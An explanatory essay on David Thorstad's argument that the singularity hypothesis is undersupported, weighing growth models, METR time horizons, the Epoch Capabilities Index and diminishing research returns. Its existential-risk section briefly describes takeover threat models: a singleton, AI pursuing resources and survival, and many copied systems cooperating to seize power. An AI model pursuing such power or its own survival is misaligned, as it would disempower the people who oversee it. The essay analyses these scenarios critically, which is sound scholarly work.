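# Thorstad's diminishing-returns argument against the singularity hypothesis

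## What Thorstad argues against, and what would follow

The singularity hypothesis is the prediction that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can improve AI systems, machine intelligence will rise faster and faster until it far exceeds that of any human. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Writers on AI now call this loop recursive self-improvement. The two fullest philosophical defenses of the hypothesis come from David Chalmers, in a 2010 article, and Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

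In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, finds those defenses too weak to support such a strong claim. Earlier critics tended to attack the concept of general intelligence or to deny that machines would reach human level any time soon. Thorstad grants Good both points for the sake of argument and questions how fast intelligence would grow and for how long.

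### A quantity, a growth rate and a break in history

Thorstad takes the outline of the definition from a 2012 anthology by Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

In Thorstad's version the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is hard to measure. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), point out that levels of intelligence may only have an order, so that one system can be more intelligent than another but not three times more intelligent. In that case "a thousand times human intelligence" has no clear meaning. They also note, following Chalmers, that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", because it can be made about any other ability that feeds back into designing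 AI.

"Accelerating growth" is ambiguous because "growth rate" has two meanings. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 grows linearly, at a steady absolute rate of one unit per step, while a quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 grows exponentially, at a steady relative rate of 100 percent per step. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both, because its percentage rate keeps rising, and it approaches infinity at a finite date. Over a thousandfold rise, these three kinds of growth differ greatly.

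| Growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Linear, adding the starting amount every year | 999 years |
| Exponential, at 2 percent a year | almost 350 years |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic, in Bostrom's model | 17.9 months |

In Bostrom's model, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and reaches infinity at 18 months. A simpler hyperbolic case, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, shows how this can happen. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit within two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general condition that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the gains compound infinitely often within that time. The rounds of improvement must therefore shrink toward zero length, and larger gains per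 round cannot produce the same result if each round takes a fixed time.

Thorstad considers exponential growth often too slow to count as an explosion, and observes that most authors have something faster in mind. This judgment fits growth of 2 percent a year better than it fits a machine going from human level to a thousand times human level in twenty years. That is slow compared with the takeoff within minutes to years that Bostrom thinks highly likely, but it would still be a break in history by most standards. Thorstad's final wording, "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth," covers exponential growth as well as the faster kind.

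The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum for a singularity at machines a hundred to a thousand times above the human level of intelligence. Chalmers has in mind a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such machines could, on the hopeful view, copy human minds into digital form or, on the grim view, make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will.

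Thorstad uses world population as an example of fast growth that did not last. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century its growth was exponential or even hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth led to an infinite population by 2026. The population in 2026 is about eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. A defender of the singularity hypothesis therefore has to show both that growth will become very fast and that it will stay fast across several orders of magnitude.

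One reader of a forum *Summary* of the argument disputed the second demand, asking why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. The reader argued that once humans are no longer the most intelligent agents, they can neither foresee nor control what comes next, however growth continues. Someone defending Thorstad replied that a short-lived acceleration yields something like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a discontinuity. One or a few sudden leaps could avoid the need for sustained growth, but anyone who relies on them has given up the appeal to recursive self-improvement. The two mean different things by a discontinuity. The reader means a loss of control, which might come with a machine only somewhat better than people, while the defender assumes Chalmers's standard, that machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice.

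### Who owes evidence to whom

Thorstad's argument is about the burden of proof, and does not try to prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible. It starts from the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is unlikely before we consider the particular evidence. Thorstad gives no figure, but suppose the prior is one in a thousand, and someone produces evidence ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Even this decent evidence raises the probability only to about one in a hundred, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough to meet the burden of proof.

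Thorstad gives four further reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis: discoveries get harder to make, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical limits close off routes to improvement, and measured performance rises much more slowly than computing power. These reasons mean that the hypothesis needs stronger arguments in its favor, and Thorstad concludes that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides them.

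An opponent can answer by supplying better evidence or by denying that the claim is so extraordinary. A commenter under the same forum post made the second reply, citing David Roodman's 2020 work on long-run economic growth. If growth over human history has been hyperbolic, it is fairly ordinary to expect that to continue, and a large rise in machine intelligence might well come with it. This weakens the case for applying the maxim. But population growth was also hyperbolic and no longer is, and the commenter conceded that a hyperbolic economy does not by itself imply a singularity in intelligence. Much of the disagreement about Thorstad's argument starts with how low the prior should be, which remains a matter of judgment.

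Thorstad softened the wording between versions. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, released as a working paper by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in November 2022, calls the growth assumptions "implausible" in its abstract. The abstract of the revised version, which the journal *Philosophical Studies* put online in May 2024, calls them "undersupported." That word fits the form of the argument better, since an assumption can lack support without being false. Until defenders meet their burden, the working paper recommends "very low credence" in the hypothesis, and the journal version recommends "low credence." Thorstad has kept the stronger opinion, though. The published paper still treats the hypothesis as improbable and still says its falsity should be uncontroversial, but now adds that others may disagree.

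### What follows for existential risk

The singularity hypothesis is the first premise of the best-known argument that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The argument comes from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If superintelligence emerges within days or months, a single project is likely to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Its system could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Two more premises concern such a system's goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

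Without an intelligence explosion, there is less reason to expect one system to get so far ahead of the rest or to have what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers." Thorstad accepts that other arguments for existential risk don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, and commends the people who make them, but thinks that making such arguments involves three extra tasks.

They have to explain how one system or group of systems would come to dominate. Slower progress gives rival projects time to compete and gives governments and the public time to learn and react.

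They have to show that less extreme abilities are enough for catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument relies on things like hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that a rogue system could cause financial disasters and misfire weapons without coming close to destroying humanity, and that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall short of existential catastrophe. Bales and colleagues describe two routes to power that don't require superintelligence. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of merely capable systems could cooperate to seize power. People might also hand power over, for instance by letting AI run military drones. Both are plausible ways of gaining influence, but Thorstad wants an explanation of how either would lead to permanent human disempowerment.

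They also have to explain why anyone should act now. If the danger is distant, today's safety research may turn out useless, much as methods for securing the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades would do little to secure current machine learning systems. Later generations will also know more and have more money. This is the weakest of the three points because it depends on when dangerous systems arrive, whereas the singularity hypothesis is about how fast systems improve once they start improving themselves. Someone can reject an intelligence explosion and still expect dangerous systems within a few years.

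Thorstad also suspects that some people give up the hypothesis and later bring it back. In a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he gives the example of the belief that existential risk is high this century but will drop by four or five orders of magnitude if humanity gets through. People explain the drop by saying that AI will by then be intelligent enough to remove the other dangers. Thorstad asks where AI would get those powers, if not from a singularity.

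Thorstad also says in the interview that arguments of this kind have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, perhaps billions, away from work such as saving lives for $5,000 each. The host, Jacob Haimes, puts total spending on AI safety in 2024 at roughly $180 million, which makes the upper end of Thorstad's range look too high.

### The weak hypothesis and the strong one

In 2025 the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied to the recent philosophical critics. They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini had used much the same definition with Bales and D'Alessandro the year before. This definition includes neither an accelerating rate nor orders of magnitude. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak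 version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They hold that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that it has much better arguments for it and less compelling objections against it. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and their own growth model.

In the podcast, Thorstad responded impatiently to talk of a "weak singularity hypothesis," without naming anyone. As Thorstad characterizes it, the weak claim is that AI will improve and reach human-level generality, but won't necessarily improve at an accelerating rate or go far beyond the best humans. Thorstad calls this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion, and accuses its proponents of using the word "weak" to back away from what people had said. Thorstad says everybody agreed on the definition until very recently, and that the 2012 anthology had settled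 it.

Definitions of the singularity have varied. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on the 2010 article, defines it as a rapid increase to intelligence far above human levels, with each generation of systems creating the next. This definition includes great height, as Thorstad says, but does not require acceleration. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds no consensus even on basic questions, such as whether the singularity is an event or a period. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) already uses the labels, calling it a weak singularity when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and a strong one when it approaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad's own discussion of the definition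 begins by noting that people have understood the term in various ways.

So the charge of retreat is too harsh as a historical account, but Thorstad is right that the two claims need separate arguments. Defenders who fall back on the weak version concede the claim that the paper attacks, and some have largely done so. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* grants that the most extreme takeoffs are "highly improbable," but maintains that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly in ways that matter for safety.

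Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's approach means that concern about AI no longer depends on hyperbolic growth. Whether the weak version is nearly as worrying depends on Thorstad's questions about dominance and power. Rapid progress, even at a steady rate, could leave institutions little time to react. A very large number of human-level systems might also do much of what the older argument expected of one superintelligence. The commenter who cited Roodman likewise suggested that AI supplying orders of magnitude more intellectual labor than humans do would matter a great deal, however intelligent each system was. But Thorstad's evidence about growth also applies to the weak version. If each improvement in AI makes the next one sufficiently harder to get, the rapid period could end before much had changed.

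## More computing power, smaller gains in performance

Thorstad's first evidence about growth is that machine performance has lagged far behind computer hardware. Processing speed and memory have grown exponentially for decades, and if machine intelligence grew in proportion to them, it would also grow exponentially for as long as those trends continued. But on almost any measure that plausibly goes along with intelligence, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear growth at best. Intelligence therefore seems to grow sublinearly, meaning that doubling the computing power less than doubles the intelligence. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power, and that hyperbolic growth would need even more.

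### Five case studies

Thorstad's main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022). They collected records of performance and computing power in five domains. The chess data, for example, run from a novice-level program of 1957 to the computer champions of 2019, which used about 100 million times as much computing power. In each domain, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the performance gain that goes with each tenfold increase in computing power.

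| Domain | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

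Chess shows why performance improves so slowly as computing power grows. If each side has ten options per turn, each extra turn a program looks ahead takes ten times as much computing. Looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means checking a million.

Thompson and colleagues credit computing power with 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these domains. The figures are shares of statistical variation, and software was improving over the same years, so better programs may explain some of the improvement credited to computing power. They defend the causal reading by noting that the US weather agency tests whether longer computer runs give better forecasts, and that organizations have paid heavily for bigger machines. But they also cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world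 champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him a few years later. The evidence is also uneven, since the protein result rests on five systems and the oil result on BP alone. The data for three other oil companies were too thin or looked unreliable.

### Two kinds of sublinear growth

In a logarithmic relation, performance plotted against the logarithm of computing power forms a straight line, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount to performance. Economists more often assume a power law, in which each tenfold increase multiplies output by a fixed factor. Both can be sublinear, but they diverge quickly. In this table, both start at 1 and double with the first tenfold increase.

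| Computing power | Logarithmic | Power law | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 64 | 1,000,000 |

Thorstad's inference holds for the logarithmic column, where going from 1 to 2 takes ten times the computing power, going from 2 to 4 takes a hundred times more, and going from 4 to 8 takes another ten thousand times. Steady doublings of performance would therefore need ever larger multiples of computing power. But Thorstad states the inference for sublinear growth in general, which is too broad, because it fails under a power law. If computing power grows tenfold every few years, the third column doubles every few years, which is still exponential growth, though slower than the growth in computing power.

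The five case studies do not clearly show whether a logarithmic relationship or a power law fits better. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws and found very small exponents, between 0.02 and 0.11 in size. In chess and Go the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the computing power goes with a rating about 12 percent higher. The power law explained 80 percent of the variation in chess and 63 percent in Go, compared with 88 and 49 percent for the logarithmic form. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one set concerns ratings and the other their logarithms, but they give little reason to insist on the logarithmic form.

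Thorstad's second argument for sublinearity is based on the growth of hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. It is implausible, but that only rules out proportionality. If intelligence rose with the square root of the number of transistors, it would have increased about 5,700-fold, and its growth would still have been exponential. Most of those transistors were also in machines that nobody used for AI, so their number is a poor guide to what happens when developers use computing power to make a system more capable.

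Thorstad also appeals to scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to predict how a model's error on unseen data falls as its size, training data or training computation grows. These formulas are usually power laws, so each tenfold increase in an input cuts the error by a roughly constant percentage. Thorstad observes that this falls short of both hyperbolic growth and the proportionality that Chalmers's argument needs. He adds that a shortage of any one input can limit the gains from increasing the others. These are fair points against Chalmers, but they don't support the claim about faster-than-exponential inputs, because under a power law exponential growth in the inputs still brings an exponential fall in the error. The formulas also don't show how much more a model can do when its error drops by a few percent.

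### The choice of scale

The weakest point in the argument is its reliance on whatever scale each domain uses. Three of the five measures have a limit. Forecast error cannot fall below zero, a protein model cannot score above 100, and a company's success rate with its wells cannot exceed 100%. Such measures could not grow exponentially for long even if the systems behind them improved enormously.

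Elo ratings have no ceiling, but the scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 800 points to a hundred to one. Ten times the computing power goes with a gain of 242 points, which multiplies a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. The odds therefore follow a power law in computing power, with an exponent of about 0.6. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, so their odds doubled about every three years. Plotting odds instead of ratings turns the straight line that Thorstad cites into an exponential curve.

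If levels of intelligence can only be ranked, as Bales and colleagues suggest may be the case, then any scale that preserves the ranking is equally valid, and neither plot is more correct than the other. "Sublinear" then describes growth in the chosen score, not in intelligence itself. This greatly weakens the appeal to performance data.

Claims of exponential growth in intelligence have the same problem, since they need a unit too. Thorstad argues that anyone who makes such claims must name a measure and show that it meets two conditions. Growth on that measure must bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and a score several orders of magnitude above the human one must confer the extraordinary powers that people attribute to superintelligence. The odds of winning at chess meet neither condition. A program can improve its odds a thousandfold without getting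 any better at writing chess programs.

Thorstad suggests that readers could start from the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring new skills, but leaves them free to choose another. He also invites critics to supply a measure that rises exponentially, and says that nobody has yet supplied a plausible one.

### METR's time horizon

A serious candidate appeared in March 2025, ten months after the journal put Thorstad's paper online. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, defined as the time they take a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. METR then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating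 its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means the system has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

In January 2026 METR published new estimates after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached five hours and twenty minutes. The exact rate depends on the tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

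Later models are too capable for the test to measure reliably. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still rising exponentially.

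So Thorstad's remark that nobody has supplied such a measure is out of date. METR compared exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential curve fit better. Doubling times have since shortened, as they would in hyperbolic growth, but two or three estimates from overlapping periods are not enough to establish that pattern.

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Over the longer period, the horizon has grown a little more slowly than that, at about 3.6-fold a year (doubling every 196 days). Since 2023 it has grown faster, at about 6.9-fold a year (doubling every 131 days).

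Some of that growth comes from better software. If software accounted for half of it since 2023, for example, computing power alone would have multiplied the horizon by about 2.6 a year, while computing power itself grew four- to fivefold. Over the longer period, the horizon grew more slowly than computing power even if all of the horizon's growth came from hardware. The relation therefore looks sublinear, as Thorstad says, but it is a power-law relation, and the horizon grew without faster-than-exponential inputs.

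The horizon meets Thorstad's other demand less well, because equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

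The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Models are also weak at judgment. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for recursive self-improvement because choosing what to test or investigate is a large part of research.

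Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and work inside a company is rarely like that. But a measure that overstates real research ability by a factor of 30 or more may not rise in proportion to it.

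METR's time horizon also can't measure how far an AI system has gone beyond humans. METR measures tasks in human working time, so a task that no human can do has no length, and a task that takes a person a thousand times longer doesn't require a thousand times the person's intelligence. The time horizon can track AI systems as they take over human work, but the part of the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad finds least supported is about how far they will go beyond humans.

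### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another widely used measure shows much the same progress as a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which resembles the statistics of school examinations. They assign every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two:

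score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and the slope measures how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gave an increase of about 0.55 units a year in the capability of the leading models.

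The scale's units are arbitrary. Stretching or shifting the scale leaves every predicted benchmark score the same, so Ho and colleagues fix it by choosing one benchmark as the zero point. Epoch's published index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A model that scores 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one that scores 130, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

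Like Elo, the index is logarithmic in odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise of 0.55 units multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.7. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that the scores track the logarithm of the horizon fairly well, explaining 85 percent of the variation. By their conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that multiplies by about 7.6 each year. The same models seem to improve linearly on one respected measure and exponentially on another, and neither result can settle the dispute about how fast intelligence grows.

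Changes of pace are more informative than the shape of the line because stretching or shifting the scale doesn't remove them. METR estimated in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speedup in capabilities as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the score still tracks the logarithm of the horizon, this upward bend means the horizon is growing faster than exponentially. But the bend covers only one year, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning about its causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the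 evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

An intelligence explosion depends on how much a given rise in the index adds to AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a moderate recent rise in the index brought a large increase in the research labor that AI supplies. If so, the index could rise in a straight line while the work that goes into the next round of improvement grows rapidly.

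## Harder discoveries and the self-improvement loop

Thorstad's second reason for doubt is that improvements get harder to find as a field matures, which limits what that extra research labor can achieve. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish live in the shallows and bite easily, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks. Many social scientists think that in nearly all research, research productivity (the progress made per unit of research effort) eventually falls after each discovery.

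### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measure research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so it covers equipment as well as people.

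The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace held from 1971 to 2014, but the industry needed eighteen times as much research to sustain it in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell eighteen-fold, halving roughly every ten years.

Thorstad adds that US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s. Part of that fall is probably due to stricter drug-testing rules rather than a shortage of ideas. In agriculture, research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 percent.

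AI research has used up some easy gains too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Developers can make each of these discoveries only once.

Thorstad considers whether AI researchers might avoid diminishing returns, and grants them one advantage. Human scientists have to master a growing stock of knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at that. But he argues that discoveries become harder no matter who does the research, because any sensible researcher makes the easy ones first. This may not matter much over a few rounds of self-improvement, but the singularity hypothesis requires many. If each round cut research productivity by a tenth, for example, fifty rounds would reduce it to about half a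 percent of its original level.

The forum user RobertM, commenting under *Summary*, argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. If so, people may have made only the easiest discoveries, and a better researcher could find many more that are easy for it but out of reach for us. Easy discoveries would then take longer to run out, perhaps much longer, but each one made would still leave fewer to find.

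### Chalmers and the case of Turing

Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that returns do not diminish. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which states that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. A system 10 percent better than its designer could then design a successor 10 percent better than itself, and 73 such rounds would produce a thousandfold gain. If each gain were instead a tenth smaller than the last, so that 10 percent was followed by 9 and then 8.1, the systems would never exceed about 2.7 times their starting level, however many rounds there were.

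Chalmers supports the thesis with one historical case. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Fast early progress is consistent with diminishing returns.

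The example also treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and the average person was small, since the computer is evidence of a large one. These objections seem right. Even a perfect example from the 1930s or 1940s would be weak evidence that proportionality holds through dozens of later rounds.

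### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's defense allows for changes in difficulty. It starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence, I, by one unit. If optimization power is proportional to I because the system improves itself, then how I grows depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises.

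| Recalcitrance | Intelligence grows at a rate proportional to | Type of growth | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | I² | Hyperbolic | Half as long as the last |
| Constant | I | Exponential | Same as the last |
| √I | √I | Slower than exponential | 1.4 times as long as the last |
| I | A constant | Linear | Twice as long as the last |

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For example, engineers who had built the first computer emulation of a human brain could quickly simplify it, and an AI system could learn from the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would last long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Bostrom concedes that work on brain emulations may soon hit diminishing returns, and humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software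 insight might produce superintelligence, but provides no evidence that this is likely.

Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and he supports this assumption with Moore's law. If systems doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, recalcitrance did fall that way. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold rise in chip research shows, and that doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would not yield even exponential growth.

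The first correction is enough to rule out recalcitrance of 1/I, under which every doubling takes the same effort. But it doesn't show that recalcitrance has risen. Recalcitrance is effort per unit, while the eighteen-fold increase is in effort per doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If each transistor counts as a unit, the research needed to add one fell by a factor of more than 150,000.

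That is a slower fall than 1/I, but it would still produce hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's equation, as would recalcitrance that fell only as 1/√I. Thorstad's stronger conclusion therefore depends on the second correction. Intelligence would have to lag very far behind hardware, for example by rising only with the logarithm of computing power, and the performance data don't show whether it does.

### Why harder need not mean slower

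Chips kept improving at the same pace despite falling research productivity because the industry kept adding researchers. The central reply to Thorstad is that AI could supply the additional research itself. Better software lets the same computers do more AI research, which might more than make up for the extra difficulty. Thorstad's evidence doesn't rule this out. A footnote in his paper explains that diminishing research productivity concerns how much progress a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI will supply.

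In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours tests the self-improvement loop by asking whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. They measure the returns to software research, r, as the number of times software efficiency (the amount of useful AI work a fixed amount of hardware yields) doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

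In the simplest model, hardware is fixed, AI does all the research, and research labor is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there is also twice as much labor to do it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the change in speed:

time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go as follows.

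| Returns to software research (r) | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress slows only in the last. With r = 2, each doubling requires 41 percent more research than the one before but still arrives sooner, because the labor has grown by 100 percent. Doubling times shrink so quickly that the model reaches infinity after about 41 months, though real software would hit some other limit first.

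Tadepalli uses a richer model with a penalty for the work that researchers sometimes duplicate when working in parallel. If doubling the research effort raises the pace of progress by only 41 percent, and r = 2, the sequence becomes 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. The acceleration is gentler, but the threshold is still r = 1 because r already includes the effect of duplication.

In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad wrongly claimed that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow," even if self-improving AI eventually does all the research. The top two rows of the table are counterexamples. The forum commenter who cited Roodman's work on economic growth pointed out the mistake, but added that the paper avoids it. Thorstad's published wording is that diminishing productivity would put "substantial downward pressure" on growth, which is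 true even when growth accelerates. He also notes that Davidson and Roodman, whose work supports faster growth, build diminishing returns into their models. He counts this as a concession, but such models can still produce accelerating growth.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, made a similar objection under *Summary* in May 2024. Sevilla cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that shows how hyperbolic growth can arise despite strong diminishing returns to innovation. Thorstad answered that his own paper never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, and that "of course they aren't," since one can always assume proportionally stronger growth. He argued that they only add to the burden of proof on defenders of the singularity hypothesis.

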